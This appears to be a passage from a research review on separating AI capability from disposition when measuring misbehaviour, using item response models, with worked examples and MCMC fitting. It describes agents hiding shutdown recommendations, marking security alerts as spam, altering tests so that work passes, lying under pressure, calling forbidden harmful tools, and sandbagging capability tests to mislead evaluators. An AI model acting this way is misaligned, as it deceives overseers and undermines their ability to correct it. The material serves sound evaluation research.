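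Fitting each benchmark separately assumes that no item depends on two traits at once. An appendix relaxes this assumption by fitting all the items together with

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d),

where d is an intercept that does the job of −b. This is the compensatory model. (Scoring safe answers as 1 does no harm here, though it would change the form of a product.) The results broadly agreed with the factor analysis. Prediction of held-out AI models improved a great deal with a second trait, less with a third and little with a fourth. A criterion that penalizes extra parameters favored two.

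The appendix is a fair test of whether items reflect more than one trait, but it can't show whether any item requires two, because an item that needed both capability and disposition could appear as one with a positive discrimination on each. The largest of these models estimated about 25,000 parameters from only 134 rows of responses, so the data would probably not have supported a more complex model.

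### Does any factor track capability?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not compare the factors with any measure of capability. They say the factor names summarize which benchmarks go together and do not necessarily name validated traits. Truthfulness looks like the best candidate for a factor that depends on both capability and disposition, since an AI model has to know the truth to tell it. But one of the two benchmarks on that factor, Do-Not-Answer, consists of harmful requests.

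The differences between factors may also come partly from how the benchmarks are scored. A language model judges the answers in all four benchmarks on refusal strictness. Only the two on contextual harm use string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer. The two on truthfulness use a classifier and a measure of text similarity. This match between factors and scoring methods could be a coincidence.

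Better evidence that the HarmBench trait mostly reflects disposition comes from an experiment in which a system prompt told AI models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. With this prompt on every item, the estimated trait rose by a median of 1.69 and a maximum of 3.94, on a scale where the standard deviation across AI models is about 1. Such a prompt doesn't remove knowledge or skill, so willingness must have a large effect on the score. The experiment doesn't show whether a lack of skill would also raise the score.

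A correlation between the three factors and a general capability score for the same AI models would be hard to interpret, because newer models are usually more capable and have also had different safety training. It would be more informative to find items on which a safe score might come from a lack of skill, and the other two benchmark studies both contain some.

### Copyrighted text and memorization

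Stewart and colleagues asked whether a HarmBench score measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used published results from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard on which two language models rate each answer. An answer passed only if both gave it a perfect safety score. The items are direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

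A model with a separate trait for each type predicted held-out responses better than any one-trait model. Its log-loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best one-trait model. This is equivalent to giving the response that occurred a typical probability of 77% instead of 72%. The traits for direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.79. The copyright trait was more distinct, correlating at 0.45 with the direct-request trait and 0.60 with the embedded-request trait.

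Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright is different because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on having memorized it. If so, capability directly affects part of a widely reported safety score. Multiplying capability and disposition would also suit this case, since an AI model that has not memorized a song can't reproduce the lyrics however willing it is. Suppose a small AI model has memorized 5% of the requested texts and reproduces 90% of those it knows, while a large one has memorized 90% and reproduces 5% of those. Both violate copyright on 4.5% of requests, so both get a safety score of 95.5%.

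The audit does not measure memorization, so it cannot separate two such AI models. Its preferred model allows only one trait per item, so the copyright trait combines memorization and willingness. The researchers also fitted exploratory models in which every item can depend on all the traits, which are again added together. These models predicted held-out responses slightly worse than the preferred model, with log-losses of about 0.28.

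That is only weak evidence against items that depend on several traits, because the exploratory models seem to have been poorly estimated. The preferred model is a special case of the exploratory model with three traits, with some discriminations set to zero, so the exploratory model should fit the training responses at least as well. The published fit statistics imply that it fitted them worse. Likewise, with one trait, the standard logistic model did much worse than the simpler Rasch model it contains. The software may have stopped before reaching the best fit, or its built-in priors may have kept the estimates away from it. Either problem could also affect a noncompensatory model fitted to 81 AI models.

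The audit also shows how a combined score can create apparent differences between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on the overall score, the two groups still differed on 13 items. When they matched the models on the score for the relevant type of item, the groups differed on only one. We would expect this if the overall score combined several traits and the developers' models had different profiles. The researchers warn that the groups were small (21 and 11 models) and that matching within a type could also hide real differences.

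### Safe answers from AI models that did not understand

In the multilingual study, an AI model might give a safe answer because it did not understand the request. Zhang and colleagues modeled the probability of a safe answer as

σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

They call θ an ability, but it measures how reliably an AI model behaves safely, and δ adjusts it for the language. The difficulty terms are β for the prompt in English, γ for the language in general, and τ for any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. Each prompt has its own discrimination, α. The other terms are all added inside one logistic function, so the formula has no separate term for a model's failure to understand the prompt.

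Of the 61 configurations (AI models with particular sampling settings), 22 were least safe in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Perhaps Grok was just as willing to help in Bengali but less able to follow the request.

The researchers had another AI model check Grok's responses for signs that it had not understood the language. Such signs appeared in about 4% of Javanese responses, the highest share for any language. Excluding those responses and the requests that the provider had blocked raised the unsafe rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% for English after the same correction.

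The correction applies the noncompensatory model by hand. It divides the number of unsafe answers by the number of cases in which Grok understood the language, which amounts to dividing P by C to find D. Since C was about 0.96, the correction barely changed the result, so poor comprehension of the language is unlikely to explain Grok's pattern.

A harmful answer requires more capability than understanding the language, though. The check counted any engagement with the content as understanding, so it would miss an AI model that followed the general topic but not the details. It would also miss one that tried to help but lacked the necessary knowledge. The scoring rubric makes this second case more of a concern, because all of its unsafe grades describe answers with at least some usable help. A failed attempt to help could therefore score as safe.

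Poor understanding can also make unsafe answers more likely. One English prompt asks how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm, but its Bengali version asks how to warm one up. Only 43% of the responses to the Bengali version were safe, and its τ was the second highest in the data set. An AI model that doesn't recognize a request as criminal has less reason to refuse it. More skill at recognizing harm would reduce unsafe answers in this example, but in the product model more capability can't reduce misbehavior.

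The full model predicted held-out responses well when it had been fitted to other responses from the same AI models, but less well for new AI models. When Zhang and colleagues left out a whole family, such as all the GPT or all the Grok configurations, simple averages for each prompt and language predicted that family's responses better than the full model did.

### Regression on features of the situation

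Järviniemi and colleagues studied behavior closer to agent misbehavior. In one of their 11 environments, the AI model decides which workplace messages a chief executive should see, and it can suppress one that recommends shutting the AI down. In another, it filters email and can mark a security alert as spam. The researchers call such acts "unsanctioned" because the motives behind them aren't always bad.

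They varied 12 features of the situations independently. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an AI model that misbehaves to achieve its goals. These included a threat to replace the AI, human review of its actions, and a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it. The other six included instructions about how independently to act, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date. In Voudouris and colleagues' terms, most of the strategic features are incentives.

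The regression gives the log-odds of unsanctioned behavior as

b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where F₁ to F₁₂ are the features and each c is the effect of one feature. When the researchers pooled data, they estimated a separate intercept, b, for every pairing of AI model and environment. An AI model that rarely misbehaves in an environment gets a low b, whether it lacks the skill or the inclination. The effects are the same for all AI models in the pool, and the researchers report them as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that a feature doubles the odds of misbehavior.

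The researchers focused on these ratios because absolute rates depended heavily on the design of the environments. Early versions typically produced no unsanctioned behavior, so they modified the environments until some appeared. They tested the modifications on randomly chosen AI models and combinations of features, to avoid building in the effects they wanted to measure. In the final data, AI models misbehaved in 21% of runs, though in many pairings they never did.

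Strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of what the regression explained. The researchers sorted the AI models into four capability groups, using METR's measurements of the length of task each model can complete. For models METR had not measured, they used release dates and related AI models. The overall influence of strategic features showed no clear upward or downward trend as capability rose. Among individual features, the most consistent trend was that more capable AI models reacted more strongly to goal conflict.

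The reaction was largest in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, particularly in an environment where a user asks the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. They almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often held it back and asked the user for clarification, even though time was short. Järviniemi and colleagues think the reasons may have been benign. They also found that the Claude 4.5 models were the most likely to remark that they might be in a test.

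The researchers say that their findings about differences between AI models are not conclusive, because the AI models also differed in training, in awareness of their situation and in how often they misbehaved at all. Each group had only five or six AI models, and developers were unevenly spread across the groups. All three Llama models were in the least capable group and all three Gemini models were in the next one up, so a trend across groups could be a difference between developers. The newest AI models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are older than Sol and Astra.

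For a few pairings, the researchers repeated the same situations 29 more times to measure how predictable the behavior was. An additive regression with extra features for each environment captured roughly half of the predictable variation on average, and the standard 12-feature version often captured much less. Some of the remaining variation could come from features whose effects depend on one another or on the AI model's capability, which an additive formula can't represent.

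### How a product would change the odds ratios

Part of the trend in goal conflict could arise even if conflict changed every AI model's disposition by the same amount. Suppose a conflict raises disposition, D, from 0.2 to 0.5 in every model, and misbehavior requires both capability and disposition.

| C | Rate without conflict | Rate with conflict | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 4.0 |
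| 0.5 | 10% | 25% | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 5% | 2.6 |

The rate is 2.5 times as high with conflict in every row, but the odds ratio rises from 2.6 to 4 as capability increases. If conflict changes the disposition component from D₁ to D₂, the odds ratio is

(D₂ / D₁) × (1 − C × D₁) / (1 − C × D₂).

A regression would therefore suggest that the more capable AI models are more sensitive to conflict. Separate intercepts don't prevent this, because the regression still uses a single odds multiplier for conflict.

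This possible explanation could be tested, but there are reasons to doubt that it accounts for much of the trend. Most of the environments demand little skill. Any AI model that can run a spam filter can mark a message as spam, so C may be close to 1 even in the least capable group. Raising C from 0.9 to 1 in the example would increase the odds ratio only from 3.7 to 4. The explanation would be stronger if weaker AI models failed to notice the conflict or to connect it to the task. That is plausible in some cases, because the environments described the conflict in several long workplace messages.

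Going from almost no capability to full capability multiplies the odds ratio by at most (1 − D₁)/(1 − D₂), which is 1.6 in the example. The change is negligible when misbehavior is rare. If conflict raised D from 0.02 to 0.05, the odds ratio would be 2.51 at a C of 0.1 and 2.58 at a C of 1.

Even in the email environment, where the Claude 4.5 models reacted strongly to conflict, capability could explain only part of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 53% of runs, and 75% of runs were meant to include a conflict. If it never misbehaved without a conflict, its rate with one was about 71%. If its C was 1 and its odds ratio was 100, an AI model with the same dispositions but a C of 0.1 would have an odds ratio of about 32 and would still look very sensitive to conflict.

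If capability and disposition are multiplied, any feature that changes disposition should look more influential in capable AI models. That includes not only goal conflict but also instructions to pursue a goal or to act independently. Järviniemi and colleagues found that AI models in all four groups responded to those instructions, but they did not report an upward trend like the one for goal conflict. The only other feature they singled out for a consistent trend was irrelevant material, and they concluded that its effect varied more by developer than by capability.

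In some of the environments, misbehavior may not require capability. In one, the AI model reviews transcripts from copies of itself, and the unsanctioned act is to recommend deployment even though the copies cheated. The five least capable AI models did this in 79% to 100% of runs, and the six most capable in 0% to 14%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some cases may be due to confusion. An AI model that fails to spot the cheating will probably recommend deployment without meaning to hide anything.

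If g is the probability of recommending deployment by mistake when an AI model can't spot the cheating, the rate becomes

C × D + (1 − C) × g.

With a D of 0.1 and a g of 0.95, an AI model with a C of 0.1 would recommend deployment in 87% of runs, and one with a C of 0.95 in 14%. Differences in capability alone could produce a drop like the one in the data. This environment did not vary goal conflict, so it can't have caused that trend. But several environments that did vary goal conflict also count omissions as misbehavior, such as failing to send an email or report an incident, and a confused AI model could easily make the same omissions.

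Järviniemi and colleagues have released their code and transcripts, so other researchers could test the product explanation. They would need to estimate C for each AI model in each environment, for instance by telling it to carry out the act and checking whether it can, and then fit the additive and product models to the same runs. If goal conflict changed disposition equally in all four groups after accounting for C, the apparent trend in sensitivity would be an effect of capability.

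## Measuring capability and disposition separately

Evaluators can estimate C separately from the misbehavior runs by adapting Whitely's method for verbal analogies, which used a separate subtask for each component. Several recent benchmarks take a related approach, either holding capability near its maximum or checking it before they look at disposition.

### Three tests of one opportunity

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate capability and disposition separately for a coding agent that could alter its tests. In a capability test, the user asks the agent to find and carry out a way to make the broken program pass, and explains that this is an authorized check for weak points. In a disposition test, the user asks for a bug fix, and the project's notes list the test files as editable and include the exact edit that would produce a pass. In a joint test, the user asks for a bug fix, and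 the agent has to discover for itself that the test files are editable and which edit would produce a pass.

The table shows results for an invented agent after 400 runs of each test.

| Test | Runs in which the agent alters the tests | Rate | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 120 | 30% | C |
| Disposition | 240 | 60% | D |
| Joint | 70 | 17.5% | C × D |

Multiplying 30% by 60% gives 18%, close to the 17.5% in the joint test. With this many runs, sampling error could explain a gap of up to about 5 percentage points, so any joint rate between 13% and 23% would have fitted the product model. A compensatory model that multiplied the odds would predict 39%. The evaluator could estimate both components without the joint test, but could not then check how they combine.

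For a weak system, the disposition test requires far fewer runs. If the notes make the weak, inclined agent fully able to cheat, estimating its θ_D with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 17 runs instead of 808.

The notes have to supply the whole capability, though. If the agent learned from them only that the test files were editable, and its own edits worked one time in ten, it would try to alter the tests in 60% of runs but succeed in only 6%. The success rate would then understate its disposition. Researchers can avoid this by including a working edit in the notes or by counting attempts instead of successes.

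A joint rate that differs from the product is harder to interpret. Suppose the hypothetical agent altered the tests in only 9% of joint runs, half the predicted rate. Perhaps the notes made cheating look acceptable, and its D is 0.3 when nobody mentions the option. Or perhaps it searches less for weak points when nobody asks it to, and its C in ordinary work is 0.15. The three rates fit both explanations equally well. The evaluator could learn more by moving the edit from the notes to a less suggestive place that the agent will still read, such as an error log. If the disposition rate falls, the notes probably did make cheating look more acceptable.

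Researchers should also compare the rates scenario by scenario. Suppose half of a test suite is easy and tempting, with C and D both at 0.9, and the other half is hard and untempting, with both at 0.1. Each component averages 0.5, so multiplying the averages predicts a joint rate of 25%. The true rate is 41%, even though the product model holds in every scenario.

### Questions that take little skill

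An evaluator can avoid having to measure capability by using items so easy that C is close to 1 for nearly every system. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) used this approach for four traits: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to give opinions beyond one's knowledge). None of these traits is misbehavior in itself. The researchers scored correct answers as 1.

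They wrote about 350 multiple-choice questions per trait. One asks a researcher to choose between a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, and a 75.2% chance of $515. The guaranteed $500 is clearly best. A system that strongly prefers risk might take the gamble, although it is worth only $387 on average. The $400 is a poor choice whatever a system's attitude to risk, so picking it suggests confusion or guessing.

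Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that a system can fail by having too much of a trait or too little. Each item therefore has a band of trait levels, from b_l to b_u, within which a system will probably answer correctly:

P = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)).

This resembles the noncompensatory model, but both curves depend on the same trait. One curve lowers P when θ is below the band and the other lowers it when θ is above, so P peaks inside the band. The factor A raises the peak to 1, and a′ makes the sides steeper when the band is narrow. If r is half the width of the band and a is the item's ordinary discrimination, then a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)².

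The gamble question has a band from −1 to 3, where negative values mean a preference for risk. When a is 1, a′ is 1.65 and A is 1.08. A system at the center of the band (θ = 1) answers correctly with probability 1. The probability drops to 0.54 at the lower edge (θ = −1) and to 0.17 at θ = −2.

If one edge of the band moves to infinity, the formula becomes the one-trait logistic model. Most misbehavior scenarios would probably be of this kind, because a system can't be too disinclined to attack someone. Such a scenario has only an upper edge, and the formula gives the probability of safe behavior as 1 − D. The formula has no term for capability, so the estimates of θ depend on the items really being easy.

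OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assigned the bands by applying a written rubric to each question. Because the bands don't depend on the responses, the researchers could estimate θ for one AI model without data from any other. This is a large practical advantage, since ordinary item response models need many test-takers. The researchers tested 12 language models, all far behind the current frontier. Ten had openly available weights and between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1.

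Each model answered the questions without a system prompt and then with seven system prompts that asked for trait levels from −3 to +3. If the method works, the estimated θ should follow the requested level. The correlation between the two was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and trait, but for introversion it was that high in only 4 of 12 models.

When o1 was told to be as cautious as possible about answering, its estimated ultracrepidarianism was −13.68 with a standard error of 393.09, which makes the estimate unusable. The model probably gave the overcautious answer to every question, so no finite value fits best, just as no finite θ_D fits best when every run is safe. Five other estimates had standard errors of 1.96, which is very large for a scale that runs from −3 to 3.

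Estimates with small standard errors could also be poor. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o and o1 both had an estimated risk aversion of −1.34, with a standard error of 0.02. But the measure of fit for both was slightly below zero, which usually means that the fitted model predicts the answers no better than a constant rate would.

Using easy items did not fully separate skill from inclination, because following the system prompt also took some skill. The Llama 3.2 model, the smallest in the study, kept a negative score for ultracrepidarianism even when its system prompt asked for a positive one. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues could not tell whether it resisted the instruction or was unable to follow it.

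The researchers then tested whether the bands help to predict which questions a model will get right. They trained some classifiers on ratings of 18 capability demands, such as logical reasoning, and others on the same ratings plus the trait bands. They compared the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. On six existing benchmarks, with a different set of 12 models, the bands raised AUROC by 0.019 when the classifier had not trained on the benchmark being tested (p = 0.0068), and by 0.0015 when it had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks (p = 0.38).

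A gain of 0.019 means about two more pairs in every hundred are in the right order. The gain is small, but it occurred in 10 of the 12 models and on benchmarks that nobody had designed around these traits. But the classifiers used the question labels, not any model's estimated θ, so the result supports the labels more than it supports the trait estimates.

### Labels for 28 traits

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to 28 traits. Several are closer to the concerns of AI safety, including Machiavellianism, need for power and cooperativeness. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions set in areas such as cybersecurity and financial advice. Each question targets the boundary between two neighboring trait levels and is labeled with its intended band. GPT-5.1 then used the rubric to assign each question a band without seeing that label.

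The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the 8,374 questions with a usable rating, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%. On average, the bands shared 80% of the levels that either of them covered. This overlap is high partly because the intended bands cover four to six of the seven possible levels. A rater that gave every question the full range from −3 to 3 would average about 71%. But that rater would be within one level at both ends for only a third of the questions, so GPT-5.1 recovered some of the intended structure.

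Agreement was worst for bands that end at 0, where about 8% matched exactly. Questions with these bands are meant to distinguish an unbiased system from a mildly biased one, which is probably the most common comparison among commercial models. Exact agreement also varied by trait, from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy.

Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the bands. Two language models from the same developer could agree on a wrong label. The battery has not yet produced an estimate of any AI system's traits, so it provides materials for measuring disposition but no evidence that the measurement works. Its main use for misbehavior may be to supply values of b_D without requiring many systems to test.

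### Simulated tools

Easy questions are a poor substitute for dangerous acts that take a lot of skill, such as a cyberattack. An evaluator can instead supply the capability for these acts. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave language models simulated tools for acts that the models could not carry out unaided. The acts fall into four areas: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security, and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources.

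In each of 979 scenarios, an agent has a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The harmful tool takes no input, so the agent only has to call it by name. The system prompt forbids calling it and describes the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, with an explanation that the software behind the tool is at fault. The agent then receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, for example about a deadline or lost revenue, and has up to 12 turns to respond to each one. A run ends when the agent calls the harmful tool or gets through all the messages without calling it.

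The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent calls the harmful tool. The table shows five of the 12 models in the study, which are all older than Sol and Astra, and the average for all 12.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
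| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Because C should be close to 1, these rates directly estimate disposition in the scenarios. The models also seem to have understood the rule. When Sehwag and colleagues asked them whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, they answered "no" in over 99% of cases.

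Scores rise under pressure partly because the agent has more chances to call the harmful tool. A run without pressure has one level, while a full run has 13, and a single call at any level counts. If GPT-4o had a constant 4.7% chance of calling the tool at each level, it would do so in 46% of full runs, almost exactly its score. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39%, about half its actual 77.8%. These figures are rough because the whole history stays in the agent's context, so the levels aren't independent. A control condition with 12 neutral reminders would show how much of the increase comes from pressure.

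Changing the tool's name raised the average score by 17 percentage points, and o4-mini's by more than 43, even though the tool did the same thing and the system prompt still warned against it. The *PropensityBench* page of Scale AI, the data company that helped develop the benchmark, gives the example of renaming "use_fake_data" to "use_synthetic_data".

An evaluator who measures disposition by pointing out an opportunity has to describe the option, and the description can change how often the system takes it. In the coding example, the system could make the edit much more often when the notes call it a "workaround" than when they call it "tampering". Reporting a range of D over several wordings would be better than reporting a single value. The wording closest to what the system would encounter in real use deserves the most weight.

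A system may also not believe that a simulated tool is real. Suppose its D is 0.2 when it believes in the tool, but it sees through the simulation in 30% of runs. If it treats those runs as a game and calls the harmful tool in 80% of them, its score is 38%. If it instead behaves carefully in those runs and never calls the tool, its score is 14%. Disbelief can therefore raise or lower the estimate, and we can't tell which happened from the score alone. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that tests with real tools in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, would be more realistic. But using real tools takes skill, so C would again become a problem for weak systems.

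Supplying a tool does not necessarily make the scenarios equal in every other way. Average scores under pressure were 55.5% in cybersecurity but 34.1% in biosecurity. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that models know more about code and so find it easier to see and justify a harmful shortcut in cybersecurity. If they are right, the design did not remove all of the difference in capability. The difference in scores could also come from safety training that concentrates on biological weapons.

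Calling a tool is also different from doing the work the tool stands for. A real attack might take hundreds of steps, and a system could abandon the attack at any of them. An evaluator who multiplies a PropensityBench score by a separately measured C to predict real attacks assumes that the extra effort does not affect disposition.

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely separate from propensity. They base this on a correlation of about 0.10 between propensity and scores on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The text describes more capable models as slightly safer, but the figure caption implies the opposite. With only 12 models, the 95% interval for the correlation is about −0.50 to 0.64. The data are therefore compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction and don't establish that the two traits are uncorrelated.

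### Checking knowledge before testing honesty

For lying, the relevant capability is knowledge. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, so a low score on a test of truthfulness may come from ignorance. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate honesty from accuracy by checking what a language model believes. The evaluator elicits the model's belief, pressures the model to say something false, and looks for a contradiction between the two answers (*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, 2025). The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples. Some require the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and others pressure it to invent statistics.

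Suppose a small model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and lies on 20% of those. A large model knows the answer to 95% and lies on 40% of those. If both always answer falsely when they don't know, the results under pressure are as follows.

| Invented model | False answers | Lies | Lies as a share of known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 52% | 12% | 20% |
| Large | 43% | 38% | 40% |

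A test that counts false answers would rank the large model as more truthful, even though that model lies twice as often when it knows the answer. The second column of percentages is C × D, so dividing it by C, the share of answers each model knows, gives D.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most of the frontier models they tested did well on existing truthfulness benchmarks but still lied substantially under pressure. This supports treating knowledge and honesty as separate traits.

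One category of the benchmark needs no belief check because the system prompt supplies the relevant facts, much as PropensityBench gives an agent the harmful tool. Evaluators can therefore compare models on the same facts. In the other categories, a model that knows more is scored on more questions, and models may be easier to pressure about obscure facts than about famous ones. Evaluators can reduce this mismatch by comparing two models only on questions where both have shown a belief.

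The main weakness is that the belief check relies on an honest answer. A model that knowingly gives the same false answer with and without pressure appears sincerely mistaken, so its lie goes uncounted. Asking the question in several neutral ways would catch a model whose answers are unstable, but not one that lies consistently.

### When a system hides its skill

A similar problem affects any capability test. Sehwag and colleagues warn that models may strategically conceal their capabilities. AI safety researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. If a system deliberately fails a share s of the capability tests that it could pass, its measured success rate is

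C × (1 − s).

The capability test then requires both skill and a willingness to show it. Like an ordinary misbehavior scenario, it multiplies two unknowns.

Suppose a system has a C of 0.9 and a D of 0.2, so it misbehaves in 18% of joint tests. If it deliberately fails half of the capability tests it could pass, its measured capability is 0.45. Dividing 0.18 by 0.45 gives a D of 0.4, twice the true value. If it deliberately fails 95% of them, its measured capability is 0.045. It then appears to misbehave four times as often as it is able to, which is a clear sign that something is wrong with the capability test.

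A system that hides its skill so thoroughly may also avoid misbehaving in the joint test. With a measured capability of 0.045 and no misbehavior in 100 runs, it would look like a weak system whose disposition is still unknown. An evaluator might approve it because it seems able to do little harm, even though it succeeds in 90% of its real attempts.

Sandbagging could also distort comparisons between systems. The systems most inclined to misbehave may have the most reason to hide what they can do, so their capability would be underestimated the most. This would create a negative correlation between measured capability and disposition even if the true traits were unrelated.

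Open refusal is easier to deal with, because the evaluator can see it and count it separately from failure. To detect hidden underperformance, the evaluator can test the same skill in a harmless setting. For instance, to check whether a coding agent can edit a test file, the evaluator could ask it to update some tests after an ordinary change to the program. If the agent does this reliably but fails at the equivalent edit in a capability test, it probably has the skill. The evaluator could also train the system to succeed at the capability test, although some of the resulting skill might come from the training.

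The measurements can set limits on disposition even if the system may have failed some capability tests deliberately. Deliberate failure can only lower the measured capability, so the true C lies between that value and 1. Under the product model, a system that misbehaves in 18% of joint tests and passes 45% of capability tests must have a D between 0.18 and 0.40, apart from sampling error. If better prompts or a harmless version of the task raise its success rate to 80%, the upper limit falls to 0.225. These limits assume that the system behaves in the joint test as it would in real use. If it recognizes the joint test and holds back, its true disposition could be higher than either upper limit.

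## Fitting the multiplicative model to a small set of AI systems

Dividing a joint rate by a capability rate gives one system's disposition on one scenario. To score many systems on many scenarios, an evaluator can fit the noncompensatory model to all the responses together. Psychometricians often test this model on a thousand or more simulated students, but an AI evaluator may have only a few dozen systems.

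Suppose an evaluator runs each of 40 systems once on each of 60 scenarios. Fifteen of the scenarios require only capability, 15 require only disposition, and 30 require both.

### Setting up the model

The responses form a matrix of zeros and ones with 40 rows and 60 columns. Each row has to describe one unchanging system, so a new version or a different scaffold gets its own row. Combining them in one row could make the estimates less accurate. Tamano and Mochihashi simulated learners whose skills changed during the test. The ordinary product model, which treats skills as constant, gave estimates of item difficulty that were off by 0.96 on average, compared with 0.31 for a version that tracked the changes.

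The evaluator then fills in a Q-matrix, the table of which components each scenario requires. With q_C and q_D as its entries, the probability of misbehavior is

P = C^(q_C) × D^(q_D).

An entry of 0 sets that component to 1. The likelihood of the whole matrix is the product of P over every misbehavior and 1 − P over every safe run. If a system runs the same scenario n times and misbehaves in k of those runs, that cell contributes P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k).

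Fitting this model requires estimating 260 values from only 2,400 responses: 80 traits, 90 difficulties (one for each single-component scenario and two for each joint one) and 90 discriminations. Fixing every discrimination at 1 reduces the total to 170.

Priors keep the estimates within a plausible range, as they did in the study of 192 AI models. Tamano and Mochihashi give each difficulty a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each discrimination a log-normal prior, which rules out negative values. One version of this log-normal prior is centered on 1 and puts 95% of its probability between 0.61 and 1.63. They also fix the scale by setting the mean of the learners' starting skills to 0 and the variance to 1.

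Priors designed for exams may not suit misbehavior. If all traits and difficulties are centered on 0, the priors imply misbehavior in about 25% of joint runs. An evaluator who expects misbehavior to be rarer can raise the prior mean of b_D to 2, which lowers this to about 9%. Simulating a few response matrices from the priors is an easy way to catch such problems.

### Sampling and checking the result

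Multiplying the priors by the likelihood gives the posterior, up to a constant. With this many unknowns, there is no simple formula for the posterior's means and widths, so researchers usually sample from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Kim and Bolt introduce the procedure in *Estimating Item Response Theory Models Using Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods*, using a one-trait model of a university mathematics placement test.

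A Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm starts from some set of parameter values and repeatedly proposes changes to them. In the simplest version, it always accepts a change that raises the posterior density, and half the time it accepts a change that halves the density. After a warm-up period, the chain visits each region of values roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. For example, the share of draws in which a system's θ_D exceeds 1 estimates the posterior probability that θ_D exceeds 1. Newer samplers such as the No-U-Turn Sampler use the slope of the posterior density to propose longer moves that are still likely to be accepted.

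Researchers run several chains from different starting points and check that they agree. The statistic R̂ compares variation between chains with variation within them and should be very close to 1. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the correlated draws in the chains. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, ran both checks on a product model of cooperation among AI agents. They used four chains of 4,000 draws for each contest entry. The effective sample sizes were above 7,000 for the middle of every posterior and above 4,300 for the tails.

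These checks test only the computation. If a system's responses contained no information about its disposition, the chains would still agree, but their estimate of the disposition would simply match the prior. All of Tešić and colleagues' chains converged, but the fitted model predicted some entries' scores poorly, and the researchers reported ability profiles only for entries where the model explained more than a quarter of the variance.

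The product model also requires checking that the two traits have the same meaning in every chain. Swapping the two components leaves the predictions for joint items unchanged, so the first trait could represent capability in one chain and disposition in another. Averaging those chains would produce meaningless trait estimates. The single-component scenarios in the Q-matrix prevent this if there are enough of them to outweigh the joint ones.

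Finally, the evaluator simulates new response matrices from the posterior and compares them with the real one. A useful comparison is the misbehavior rate on joint scenarios among mismatched systems, such as those that did badly on the capability-only scenarios and often misbehaved in the disposition-only ones. The overall misbehavior rate is less useful because the additive model would probably reproduce it too.

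### How well each method recovers known values

MCMC is one of four methods that psychometricians have used to fit these models. They test a method by simulating responses from known traits and difficulties, fitting the model, and measuring how far the estimates are from the true values.

Marginal maximum likelihood averages the likelihood over an assumed distribution of traits, usually a normal one, which leaves only the item parameters and the shape of the distribution to estimate. The researcher then scores each test-taker. *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis* uses this method and supports it with a recovery simulation. The method suits 40 hand-picked AI systems less well, because they are not a random sample from any population. The usual scoring step also treats the item estimates as exact, so the standard errors of the traits are too small when those estimates are poor.

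MCMC avoids this last problem because every draw contains both traits and item parameters, so uncertainty about the items carries over to the systems' trait estimates. Bolt and Lall (2003) applied MCMC to both kinds of model in *Estimation of Compensatory and Noncompensatory Multidimensional Item Response Models*. On an English placement test meant to measure two skills, the additive model had smaller standard errors than a product model with fixed discriminations. Tamano and Mochihashi summarize Bolt's work as showing that noncompensatory models need large samples and, even then, give less precise estimates than compensatory models.

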